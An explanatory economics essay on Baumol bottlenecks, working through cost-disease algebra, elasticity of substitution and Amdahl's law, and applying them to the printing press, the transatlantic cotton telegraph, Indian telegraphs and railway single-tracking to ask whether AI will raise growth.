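# Baumol bottlenecks: why faster information processing has not raised economic growth, and whether AI differs

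## How a few slow tasks can hold back a whole economy

A Baumol bottleneck is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits how much an economy can gain from rapid progress everywhere else. The name comes from William Baumol (1922–2017), an American economist who asked in the 1960s why orchestras, schools and city governments kept getting more expensive while factory goods got cheaper. Other economists have since applied his reasoning to the question of why the printing press, the telegraph and the computer each made some kind of work with information many times cheaper without directly causing a lasting rise in economic growth. Economists now disagree on whether slow tasks will also hold back the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) or whether AI will end up doing those tasks itself.

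In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, although a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. At that rate, average income doubles roughly every 35 years. The Great Depression and the Second World War pushed the economy off this trend only temporarily. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, asked on his blog Conversable Economist (2026) what somebody in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper. That person probably would not have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

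The steady growth trend doesn't prove that computers did little, since nobody can observe the same economy without them. In the slides for a talk of the same title, Jones raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. That would still leave unexplained why growth stayed within its old range even though computers have improved enormously and firms use them almost everywhere.

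### Baumol's two sectors

The argument began with a study of theatres and orchestras that Baumol and the economist William Bowen did for the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, and published in 1966 as *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*. Baumol (1967) turned their idea into a model of a whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. One of his examples is a half-hour piece for horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and there is no good way to do it with less. A manufacturer can keep cutting the hours that go into an air conditioner because the buyer neither knows nor cares how many there were, but a pupil or a concertgoer is more or less paying for the hours themselves.

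Baumol's model has two sectors, and he ignored every cost except labour to keep the algebra short. In the slow sector, an hour of work always yields the same output. In the fast sector, output per hour grows at a steady rate r. Workers can change jobs, so in the long run both sectors have to pay about the same wage, and that wage rises with productivity in the fast sector.

If r is 2%, wages and output per hour in the fast sector both rise 2% a year, so its cost per unit stays the same. The slow sector pays the same rising wage, but its output per hour doesn't grow, so its unit cost rises 2% a year indefinitely. This is the cost disease, and it happens even when nobody in the slow sector has become lazy or wasteful. Baumol used it to explain why reforming mayors could not find the waste they had promised to cut. Most of a city's budget went to slow-sector services such as schools, police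 and hospitals.

The cost disease's effect on growth depends on how buyers respond as the slow good becomes more expensive. If they cut back on it just enough to keep the ratio of spending on the two goods constant, each sector keeps its share of workers, growth continues at the same pace, and output of the slow good shrinks relative to output of the other. Baumol thought this relative decline had already happened to large stately houses and fine hand-worked furniture.

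Suppose instead that buyers insist on the same mix, so many lessons for so many cars, or that a government pays subsidies to preserve the mix. Each year the fast sector needs fewer workers to keep up its side and the slow sector needs more. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers, which starts at some value K, grows at rate r. After t years the fraction of workers left in the fast sector is

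1 / (1 + K·e^(rt))

where e^(rt) is the factor by which fast-sector productivity has grown. Total output grows at r times this fraction. As the fraction shrinks toward zero, growth goes with it.

Suppose r is 2% and each sector starts with half the workers. Growth begins at 1% a year and falls to 0.54% after fifty years and 0.24% after a hundred, when 88% of the workers are in the slow sector. Faster progress in the fast sector raises growth only for a while. If r is 10%, growth begins at 5% a year but is below 0.1% after fifty years. In both cases total output can at most double, and a higher r only brings the economy to that limit sooner. The limit exists because, even if cars needed no labour, the economy could do no better than move its car workers into lessons.

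Growth falls to zero because Baumol assumes that the slow sector never improves. If that sector instead grows at, say, 1%, the same algebra gives total growth of 1% plus the gap between the two sectors' growth rates times the fraction of workers in the fast sector. That fraction still shrinks, so total growth gradually falls to the slow sector's rate of 1%.

Baumol did not think the line between the sectors was sharp. He observed that a jet aircraft raises the productivity of a New York professor who flies to California to lecture, and that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. The second example counts against the pessimistic version of the story. One recording of the quintet can reach millions of listeners with no extra work from the players, and if listeners are content with recordings, the bottleneck is mostly gone.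 How severe a bottleneck is therefore depends heavily on how readily people accept more of one thing in place of another.

### How a fast task loses its weight

Economists measure that readiness with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which users raise the quantity of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. A task is a step in producing something, whether people or machines do it. At σ = 0, users want fixed proportions whatever the prices, as in Baumol's constant-mix case. At σ = 1, a 1% fall in a task's relative price raises its relative quantity by 1%, so each task keeps a constant share of spending. Tasks with σ below 1 are complements, and each is essential.

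The standard way to write this down is a production function with a constant elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use one as the basis for a forecast of growth under AI. For σ below 1, let m stand for (1−σ)/σ, a positive number. Output Y then depends on the task quantities Y1, Y2 and so on through

1/Y^m = a1/Y1^m + a2/Y2^m + …

where the a's are constants that reflect how important each task is. At σ = 0.5, m equals 1 and the formula is a weighted harmonic mean. If Y1 grows without limit, its term on the right falls to zero and stops mattering, and the other terms stay where they were. An infinite supply of one task, or of all tasks but one, still leaves output finite.

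The effect of a small improvement can be calculated without knowing σ. If a task accounts for 5% of a firm's costs and becomes 10% more productive, the firm can produce the same output for about 0.5% less money, or about 0.5% more output for the same money. Adding up such gains across all tasks gives a general rule of growth accounting. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of capital and labour combined, equals the sum of each task's productivity growth weighted by its cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Baumol's two-sector result is a case of this rule, since labour was the only cost and the fraction of workers in a sector was its cost share.

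But the shares change. When σ is 0.5 and the relative price of a task halves, users buy about 41% more of it but spend 29% less on it. Whenever σ is below 1, a task that keeps getting cheaper relative to the others makes up a shrinking share of costs, so its weight in growth also falls.

Suppose an information task accounts for 5% of costs and improves 50% a year, while everything else improves 1% a year, and σ is 0.5. Growth accounting uses continuously compounded rates, in which 50% a year is about 41%, so the task initially adds 5% of 41%, or about 2 percentage points, to annual growth.

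| Year | Productivity of the task (start = 1) | Its share of costs | Points it adds to annual growth | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 1.9% | 0.8 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 3,300 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 1.0% |

In year twenty the task is still improving at 50% a year, as it was in year one, but it now adds little to economic growth because the economy spends almost nothing on it. If σ had been 1, the task's share of spending would have stayed at 5% and it would have kept adding 2 points a year to growth indefinitely. If σ had been 2, the task would have taken nearly three quarters of all spending within ten years, and the whole economy's growth rate would have been approaching the task's.

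Economists often judge how much a task matters by its current share of the economy, which is reliable only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi, in *Research Agenda*, compare US electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so a slight improvement in either would do about the same good. But losing much of its electricity would hurt a country far more than losing much of Walmart.

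The evidence that σ is below 1 is indirect. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. These include a literature survey with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper bounds because firms in those studies could also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which σ leaves out. The inference is reasonable, but none of the studies measured substitution between tasks.

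Spending on computers is a second piece of evidence. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of US business income that goes to computers as a return on capital rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as the amount of computing grew enormously. If σ is below 1, falling computer prices would produce that decline. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes how automation, the switch of tasks from people to machines, raises the machines' share of income while cheaper machines lower it. The share may have risen in the late 1990s because the effect of automation was larger then.

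Industry data are consistent with this. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus examined US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that the technologically stagnant ones had rising relative prices and falling relative output, while their share of the economy grew. Buyers shifted away from these industries, so the fixed mix was too strict an assumption, but they didn't shift enough to keep the industries' share from rising. A σ between 0 and 1 would produce this pattern. Growing incomes may also explain part of that increase, since richer people tend to want more schooling and health care at any price.

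### The ceiling on the gain

How much more could the economy produce if a set of tasks that accounts for a share s of costs became free?

The answer depends on what happens to the people who used to do those tasks. Assume first that none of them move to other work. In a competitive economy each term on the right-hand side of the production function, as a fraction of the total, equals the cost share of its task. Free tasks are available without limit, so their terms vanish and a fraction 1−s of the total remains. The new value of 1/Y^m is therefore 1−s times the old one, and solving for output gives

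gain without movement = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the version that Jones and Tonetti use. Now let the freed workers, and whatever other resources the free tasks used up, move to the remaining tasks. The remaining tasks previously had a fraction 1−s of all resources and now have everything, so their quantities grow by a further factor of 1/(1−s), and output grows by the same factor. Multiplying the two gives

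gain with movement = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a corresponding formula for a laboratory that can shift its budget freely between machines and researchers. The two formulas can give very different results.

| σ | s = 5%, no movement | s = 5%, with movement | s = one third, no movement | s = one third, with movement |
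|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 8% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 23% | 238% | 406% |

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines did half of all work now done by people, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, near the low end of this table, GDP would rise by just under a fifth if the people whose work was automated did nothing else. If they took up the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, GDP would rise by 78%. That gain is about four times as large, but still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

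Real economies fall somewhere between the two formulas, and are closer to one or the other depending on how much time people have to retrain and move. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, has a separate setting for how fast workers switch tasks. The bottleneck loosens when workers switch quickly to tasks that machines cannot yet do, because more of those tasks get done, and it tightens when they switch slowly. The table holds σ fixed, but in practice it can change as firms redesign their work around whatever has become cheap, and in twenty years people may routinely use substitutes that nobody would accept today.

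In the row for σ = 0 with movement, the formula is 1/(1−s), which engineers know as Amdahl's law. The law applies to a program in which every step has to run, so no amount of one step makes up for a lack of another. If steps that take a share s of the running time can be split among N processors, the program runs 1/(1−s+s/N) times as fast. With unlimited processors, that becomes 1/(1−s). The time saved corresponds to the freed workers, because the machine can spend it on the remaining steps.

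The IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), using words and measurements rather than a formula. He reported that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions computers executed had managed data, and that this housekeeping had to run in sequence. By the formula, 40% of unavoidable sequential work caps the speedup at 2.5 times. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third, and he put the limit at a speedup of five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

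Benjamin Jones describes Amdahl's law as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 rather than 0. Both descriptions are right, because the formula without movement has the exponent σ/(1−σ), which equals 1 at σ = 0.5 and so gives the same 1/(1−s). The law also assumes a fixed job size. People with faster computers often run bigger jobs, where more of the work is parallel, and the speedup can then go well beyond Amdahl's limit. Something similar happens in an economy when people find new uses for a task that has become cheap.

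In a related economic model, a weak task does damage by failing. Michael Kremer proposed this O-ring model of economic development in 1993, partly with the 1986 *Challenger* accident in mind. The space shuttle exploded after cold weather made its O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, too brittle to hold. In Kremer's model, the quality of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. If ten steps each go right 99% of the time, the product is sound about 90% of the time. If one of those steps drops to 50%, the product is sound about 46% of the time. In 2011, Charles Jones extended the idea to production functions with σ below 1 and called the tasks that hold output down "weak links", a term that now means much the same as "bottleneck".

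### A higher level or faster growth

Every figure in the table of ceilings is a one-time gain. Output ends up 11% or 50% higher than it would have been, and afterwards it grows only as fast as the remaining tasks improve. But the gain can take a long time to arrive, and in the meantime it looks like faster growth. A 50% gain spread evenly over 25 years adds about 1.6 percentage points to growth each year, so an economy used to growing 2% a year would grow about 3.6% a year for a generation.

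Growth can stay at a higher rate only if the slow tasks start to improve faster or tasks keep moving out of the slow group. Aghion and his colleagues give an example of the second case, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so some always remain. Output then grows at a steady rate, even though each task becomes less important once it is automated. About two thirds of income still goes to labour, for the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do. They describe growth in such an economy as limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

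This suggests one way to reconcile Baumol's model with the 2% trend. Taken literally, the model predicts that growth should slow toward the rate of the slowest sector, but US growth did not slow over 150 years. A long series of one-time gains, each shifting more work from people to machines, could have kept growth steady. If so, computers were one more of these gains. This explanation is possible but has hardly been tested, because several others would also predict steady growth.

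### Two ways to have a small effect

When a technology makes a task vastly cheaper but the economy barely grows, the reason is often the task's small share of costs rather than a bottleneck in essential complementary tasks. Suppose a task that accounts for 0.1% of costs becomes 20 times more productive. Even at σ = 1, where no bottleneck holds back the gains, total output rises by only 0.3%.

If tasks with a third of all costs get the same 20-fold improvement, output rises to 2.7 times its old level at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 1.8 times if workers move and to 1.5 times if they don't. Here the bottleneck from the other tasks prevents most of the gain that the improvement could have delivered.

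A historian can tell the two cases apart by looking at the task's share of costs before its price began to fall. In the worked example above, the information task started at 5% of costs and added 2 points a year to growth. Over twenty years, the bottleneck shrank that share to 0.1%. Someone who looked only at the later figure would wrongly conclude that the task had always been too small to matter.

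## The printing press: a large gain in a very small industry

Johannes Gutenberg had a movable-type printing press working in Mainz, Germany, by about 1450. Until then Europeans had mostly copied books by hand, and a copyist could copy about 3,000 words of plain text a day. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, calculates that one Bible took 136 days of labour at that speed. Handwriting also took about twice as much space per word as modern print, which raised the cost of materials and binding.

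### How far the price of books fell

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that book prices fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500. Clark measures productivity in English book production over a longer period by dividing a building craftsman's wage by the price of a standard book. This works because nearly all the costs of a book, even paper and parchment, were ultimately wages. Productivity grew 2.6% a year from the 1450s to the 1550s, 0.8% a year over the next century, and then apparently not at all until the 1850s. The first two rates compound to a 13-fold gain in the first hundred years and a 29-fold gain over two hundred.

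Other estimates are lower. *Historic trends in book production*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, cites a 20-fold rise in productivity over the first two centuries of printing and a roughly fivefold fall in Dutch book prices between 1460 and 1550. The English figures have an uncertain baseline, because Clark found only 32 price quotes from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied a lot in size and quality.

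The labour of copying fell much further than the price of books, by a factor of 341 in one estimate that AI Impacts cites. But people still had to make the paper, bind the sheets and sell the books, and printers now had to set type. If copying had made up 67% to 80% of the cost of a manuscript and the other costs had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a threefold to fivefold fall in price, which is about what happened in the early decades. The other steps were therefore a bottleneck, but they must have become cheaper over time, because Clark's 13-fold gain would otherwise have been impossible.

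### Two hundredths of one percent of national income

In the first decade of the sixteenth century, England produced about 20,000 volumes a year, worth 0.02% of national income by Clark's estimate. By the 1550s output had risen to 100,000 volumes a year, or 0.11% of national income. Even fast productivity growth in so small an industry added almost nothing to the national rate under the cost-share rule of growth accounting.

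In the course notes *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2002) applies the same rule to British industries between 1780 and 1860, using estimates by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. Cotton makes a good comparison with early printing because productivity happened to grow exactly as fast in both.

| Industry | Productivity growth per year | Share of national income or output | Points added to national growth per year |
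|---|---|---|---|
| Books, with the share of the 1500s decade | 2.6% | 0.02% | 0.0005 |
| Books, with the share of the 1550s | 2.6% | 0.11% | 0.003 |
| Cotton, 1780–1860 | 2.6% | 7% | 0.18 |

Cotton alone accounted for almost a third of Britain's productivity growth in those eighty years. Printing would have raised English productivity by less than 0.3% over a century, even using the larger of its two shares. Nobody could detect so small a gain in national figures that rise and fall with the harvest. Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small" in an earlier paper, which Dittmar quotes.

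English nail makers, Clark notes, became nearly seven times as productive between 1200 and the late eighteenth century, but as with printing, this made little difference to the wider economy, because nails were a small part of the cost of a building. Most people spent nearly everything on basic food, clothing and shelter. Productivity gains would have looked larger to people who bought more than these basics. Clark calculates the real wages of priests, doctors and lawyers, assuming that they had modern tastes in food, reading and furnishings and that their pay moved in line with farm wages. By the mid-seventeenth century their real wages would have been nearly 2.5 times the level of 1280–1349, while those of farm workers rose by only a third.

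Spending on books was very probably a small share of English national income before printing too. The figure of 0.02% dates from half a century after Gutenberg, by which time book prices had fallen by two thirds. Even if the English had bought as many books in 1450 as they did after 1500, they would have spent only about 0.06% of national income on them, and they almost certainly bought fewer.

The share then rose about fivefold by the 1550s while books kept getting cheaper. If books and other goods had been complements and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen. Rising literacy and the religious disputes of the Reformation probably account for some of the increase, so it doesn't cleanly measure the elasticity of substitution. But the book industry was tiny from the start, rather than a large industry that a bottleneck had shrunk.

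National statistics may also miss some of the benefit to readers. In *Sweet Diversity*, Hersh and Voth argue that standard real wage indices leave out the gains from new goods. They estimate that sugar, tea and coffee were worth perhaps 10% of income or more to the English by 1800. Printed books were effectively a new good for people who could never have afforded a manuscript. But the 10% estimate can't be applied to books, because working-class households in 1800 spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on sugar, tea and coffee.

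### Faster growth in cities with presses

Clark's calculation includes what book buyers saved but not what readers did with what they had read. Dittmar looked for those effects in the growth of European cities. Cities where printers had set up presses before 1500 grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, he puts the advantage at 21 percentage points over the century, when the average city grew by 30%. The cities with presses had grown no faster than the others before printing arrived.

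Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument, a variable that affected whether a city got an early press but had no other influence on its growth. In 1450 only a few men in Mainz knew how the technology worked, and it spread outward as printers left to set up presses elsewhere. The first known published instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540. A city near Mainz therefore had a better chance of getting an early press, whatever its prospects. When Dittmar uses only the differences in adoption that distance predicts, he still finds a very large effect.

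Distance from Mainz did not predict city growth before printing, which supports the design. But this result can't rule out a later influence that also weakened with distance. The Reformation, which began in Germany in 1517, is an obvious candidate, and Dittmar discusses religion separately.

Dittmar thinks printing helped cities mainly by teaching commercial skills. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics text, was for young people going into trade. Books like it worked through currency conversions, interest payments and the division of profits. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and printers had produced hundreds of merchants' manuals by 1550. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities grew more where printers produced more material for business education. The amount printers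 produced depended partly on how many of them were competing. On an LSE blog, the two economists also report that prices fell fastest where competition increased.

The gains stayed local partly because books were heavy, fragile and easily damaged by damp. According to Dittmar, a journey of about 360 kilometres added 20% to a book's price in the late sixteenth century. Carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. Reprinting a book was often cheaper than shipping it. Printers' workshops also became meeting places for scholars, merchants and craftsmen, which cities without a press lacked.

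Printing could have had this large an effect on cities and almost none on a country's economy. Early modern cities had more deaths than births, so they grew by drawing in migrants, and much of a printing city's population gain was a loss for other places. Cities also held a small share of the population. Suppose 5% of a country's people live in cities with presses, and those cities grow by an extra 21 points over a century. That moves about 1% of the country's population. If each migrant produces 50% more than before, national output ends up 0.5% higher, which adds about 0.005 points to annual growth. This is more than the direct saving on books, but still too small for historians to see in national data.

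The example assumes that printing made only the migrants more productive. If the manuals also helped merchants who already lived there do better work, the national gain was larger, but we cannot tell from population figures how much larger.

### The tasks that printing left alone

The press did not shorten the time it took to write or read a book. It also did not help with letters, deeds and accounts, which usually needed only one copy.

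Printing made teaching easier, but learning to read still took a teacher and years of a pupil's time. Dittmar cites the autobiography of Thomas Platter, who started school in the early sixteenth century and later became a professor and printer. At one of his schools, nine men lectured in the same room at the same hour. No pupil had a printed book, so the teachers had to dictate every text before they could explain it. Cheap schoolbooks removed the need for dictation, but teachers still had to explain the texts.

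Printing did even less for farming, building and clothmaking, which accounted for most spending. A manual could describe a craft, but industrial techniques spread mainly when skilled workers moved from place to place.

Transport is the closest thing to a true bottleneck in the city data. The growth advantage of early printing cities came largely from ports, and ports with a press gained more than the separate advantages of a port and a press would suggest. Merchants with cheap water transport could use better arithmetic and bookkeeping in long-distance trade. Inland merchants could buy the same manuals, but they still had to pay for carts. Complementary tasks are each worth more where the other is cheap, so slow, expensive transport probably limited what printing could do for commerce. But copying's small share of costs is enough on its own to explain why cheaper copying had no visible effect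 on national productivity.

### When English productivity began to rise

All of this assumes that national growth stayed the same after Gutenberg. Income per person is a poor test of that before 1800, because rising living standards tended to increase the population, and more people working the same land pushed wages back down. Productivity is a better test, but economists disagree about its history in England.

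Clark estimates English productivity from what workers, landowners and owners of capital earned, adjusted for prices. An updated version of his series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500.

They start from the relation between wages and population. The Black Death and later plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. From the wage rise after the Black Death, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1% more people lowered wages by about 0.7%. In the simplest version of their model,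 then,

productivity growth = wage growth + 0.7 × population growth

If the population rises 10% and wages don't change, productivity must have risen by about 7%. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which had not happened in the previous three hundred years. In the full model, which also includes capital and the declining importance of land after 1760, productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

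The series by Bouscasse and colleagues is more believable than Clark's. It relies on wages and population, which are among the best-measured quantities of the period, and the economic historian Robert Allen separately estimated that productivity in English farming rose 162% between 1500 and 1850. Flat productivity is also hard to reconcile with cotton mills, steam engines and railways, and Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series would be inexplicable if they were real. However, the newer estimate assumes that wages followed what workers added to output. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay people, the estimate would wrongly include the resulting wage increases as productivity growth, although Bouscasse and colleagues expect this error to be small.

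Neither series shows productivity rising between 1450 and 1600, so the dispute matters mainly for the period after that. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, productivity growth went from zero to about 0.2% a year around 1600 and stayed there for two centuries, so a lasting rise in growth did follow the printing press, about 150 years later. They name printing and the spread of literacy as one plausible cause, alongside the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of independent farmers and the expansion of foreign trade, and the timing fits all of them.

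Cheaper books cannot have produced this directly. Productivity in printing was growing 0.8% a year by then, so books would have had to make up a quarter of national income to add 0.2 points. Any larger contribution must have come through what people learned from books. Growth of 0.2% a year was only a tenth of the modern American rate. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, judges that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to make much difference to growth. Economic historians still dispute whether printing had a delayed effect through science.

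## The telegraph: instant news, slow ships

The printing press made copies cheap, but a letter still travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Samuel Morse's telegraph, which he demonstrated between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, removed that limit on land. Engineers laid a cable under the English Channel in 1851, but the first lasting cable between Britain and the United States came only in July 1866, after almost ten years of cables that snapped or failed.

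Hardly anyone expected the 1866 transatlantic cable to work, so merchants could not have prepared for it, which makes it a good natural experiment. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender 2018) uses it to measure how faster news affected the cotton trade, then the most important trade between Britain and the United States. Before the cable, the latest Liverpool prices were on average ten working days old when New York merchants read them, compared with 1.3 days afterwards.

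### Cotton prices in New York and Liverpool

Steinwender collected daily reports from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for the year before the cable and the year after. Both papers quoted prices for the same grade of cotton, and the New York paper also listed shipments and freight charges.

In the year before the transatlantic telegraph, cotton cost an average of 2.56 pence a pound more in Liverpool than in New York, or 16% of the New York price. In the year after, the average gap fell by 35% to 1.65 pence. The gap also became steadier, with its variance falling by 93%. Exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37%, from 460 to 632 bales a day, and fluctuated more because merchants could now respond to changes in British demand.

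The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so the trade's return to normal might have caused some of these changes. When Steinwender adjusts for freight costs and the supply of cotton reaching New York, the price gap still falls by about as much. She also uses short disruptions within each year. Before the cable, bad weather delayed steamships, and afterwards breakdowns interrupted the cable for a few days at a time. The price gap swung more widely whenever the news was older. The rise in exports is harder to attribute to the cable, because it was larger than her model predicts. She suggests that cautious merchants had been shipping less when they had to guess.

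### From price gaps to an 8% gain

A merchant who bought cotton in New York had to predict what it would sell for when it reached Liverpool. The news was ten days old and the crossing took another ten, so the prediction was for about twenty days after the last known price. The cable cut this gap to about eleven days.

Suppose merchants underestimate demand and ship too little. Cotton then sells in Liverpool for more than it cost in New York plus freight, and the difference, g, is what one more bale would have been worth. Each additional bale would have lowered the Liverpool price and raised the New York price, narrowing the gap by some amount b, so g/b bales are missing. The first of them would have gained g and the last almost nothing, for an average of g/2. The total loss is therefore

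loss = g² / (2b)

Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, so the swings matter more than the average. Shipping too much causes a loss in the same way.

Estimating b is difficult because prices and quantities usually affect each other. Steinwender avoids this problem on the Liverpool side by relying on the shipping delay. Merchants had decided days earlier how much cotton would land on a given day, so that quantity could not respond to the day's price. The daily losses add up to about £838,000 in the year before the cable and £109,000 in the year after. The difference is 8% of the value of the cotton exports, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 13%. About three quarters of the difference came from cotton arriving in the right weeks, and the rest from an increase in trade.

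Steinwender also expresses the gain as 3% of all US exports, assuming that other cotton ports gained as much as New York and that other goods gained nothing. This implies that cotton made up a little over a third of exports. Fessenden (2018), in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*, puts the share higher before the war, at almost 60% in 1860. The table shows both cases, with exports taken as roughly 6% of US national income.

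| Step | Steinwender's 3% of exports | Cotton at its 1860 share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain as a share of cotton exports | 8% | 8% |
| Cotton as a share of all exports | 37% | 60% |
| Gain as a share of all exports | 3% | 4.8% |
| Exports as a share of national income | 6% | 6% |
| Gain as a share of US national income | 0.18% | 0.29% |

Steinwender very roughly estimates, Fessenden reports, that the United States received 75% of this gain, which would be 0.13% to 0.22% of US income. The British economy was about as large, so the other quarter, Britain's, would be worth 0.05% to 0.07% of British income. Even if the whole American gain had arrived over ten years, it would have added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth.

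The estimate leaves out some later benefits. Merchants needed to store less cotton in Liverpool, and they began trading cotton futures, which let them fix a price in advance. Other goods probably gained something too. But even if every American export had gained the full 8%, the total would have been only about 0.5% of national income.

### What the cable could not speed up

The £109,000 loss that remained after the cable was about 1.3% of export value by Steinwender's formula. Merchants could have avoided it only by predicting how demand would change during the crossing, which a faster telegraph would not have helped them do. News now took one day and cotton took ten, so shipping accounted for nearly all of the remaining delay.

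Growing the cotton was a much tighter limit. American production fell from four million bales to one million during the Civil War, and was still only about half its pre-war level in both harvest years around the cable's arrival. Better news could help merchants send a bale to Liverpool in the right week, but it could not replace the missing two million bales or reduce the work of spinning. Mill owners had paid so much for their machinery that they tried to keep it running all week, with workers doing 72 hours plus overtime. By the ceiling formula, even free news could not have raised output much while all this work stayed the same.

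### Telegraphs before railways in India

The Atlantic already had regular steamships when the cable arrived, but India in the 1850s had few paved roads. Rain made the unpaved ones almost unusable, and some caravans took months to arrive. But the British government was building telegraph lines quickly, mainly for its army and administrators, and by 1860 India had 14 miles of telegraph for every mile of railway. If information is useless without good transport, these early lines should have done nothing for the grain trade.

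Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021), in *Information and Price Convergence*, tested this with rice and wheat prices from up to 192 districts between 1862 and 1920. They compared the price gap between each pair of districts before and after a telegraph or railway linked them, allowing for changes that affected all of India.

Even without a railway, a telegraph link narrowed the gap by about 7 log points for wheat and 13 for rice, from an average of about 50 in the early 1860s. Log points are close to percentages when differences are small. For pairs with both a railway and a telegraph, the gap narrowed by about 9 points for wheat and 17 for rice. The value of transport alone can't be separated out, because railway companies ran private telegraph lines beside their tracks.

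The size of the effect depends a lot on the comparison. In a simpler comparison, a telegraph without a railway narrows the gap by less than 1 point for wheat and by 3.6 points for rice. The larger figures come from treating districts within 100 miles of a telegraph or railway separately, since traders there could hear the news by word of mouth. This correction is sensible, but it leaves the wheat result less secure than the rice result.

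The telegraph's effect also depended on transport. Telegraphs narrowed price gaps more between districts on the Ganges or the well-kept Grand Trunk Road, and less between districts that were far apart. News and transport behaved like complements that are not needed in fixed proportions. Better news let traders send the same bullock carts to the places where grain was scarcest, but it was worth more where moving grain was cheap.

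The spread of telegraphs and railways after 1862 explains only 15% of the fall in India's wheat price gaps and 28% of the fall for rice, partly because many districts already had a telegraph by then. Andrabi and colleagues measured prices rather than output, so their results can't be used to measure how much richer India became.

### Information in place of track

The telegraph reduced how much of one slow task the railways had to do. This is the best evidence against the impression so far that it only sped up one task while others stayed slow.

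Early American railways ran trains in both directions on a single track. Dispatchers relied on timetables and could not tell where a late train was, so they left long intervals between trains to avoid collisions. A second track would have prevented head-on crashes, but the telegraph was cheaper. From 1851, station managers could use it to find out which trains were on their stretch of line. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* cites an estimate that double-tracking the American network in 1893 would have cost $957 million. The telegraph company Western Union had a book capital of $123 million that year. The avoided expense was about a tenth of all US railway capital, which a table in Chest of Books' *Capitalization* puts at $9.4 billion in 1890.

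The economic historian Alexander Field estimated the efficiency gain from single tracks at around 7% of GDP by 1890, according to Fessenden. This is probably the value of the missing track as a share of one year's GDP, which makes it look much larger than the gain from cotton. The $957 million would be 7% of a GDP of $13.7 billion, a plausible size for the US economy at the time. A railway that avoids building a track saves the yearly cost of financing and maintaining it. At 6% interest, the financing alone comes to $57 million a year, or 0.4% of GDP. Spread over the four decades after 1851, this adds about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth. Even that may be too high, because it assumes railways would have doubled every line, and on quiet routes they might have run fewer trains instead.

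Like the railways, other businesses saved capital this way. In his essay *Communications*, Field writes that manufacturers used their plant more fully and that wholesalers and retailers turned over their inventory faster. In *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management* (1992), he writes that these savings are more certain than the contribution of faster price information to growth, which he calls unclear. In *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade* (1998), he judges that faster share trading probably benefited society less than better control of trains and inventory did.

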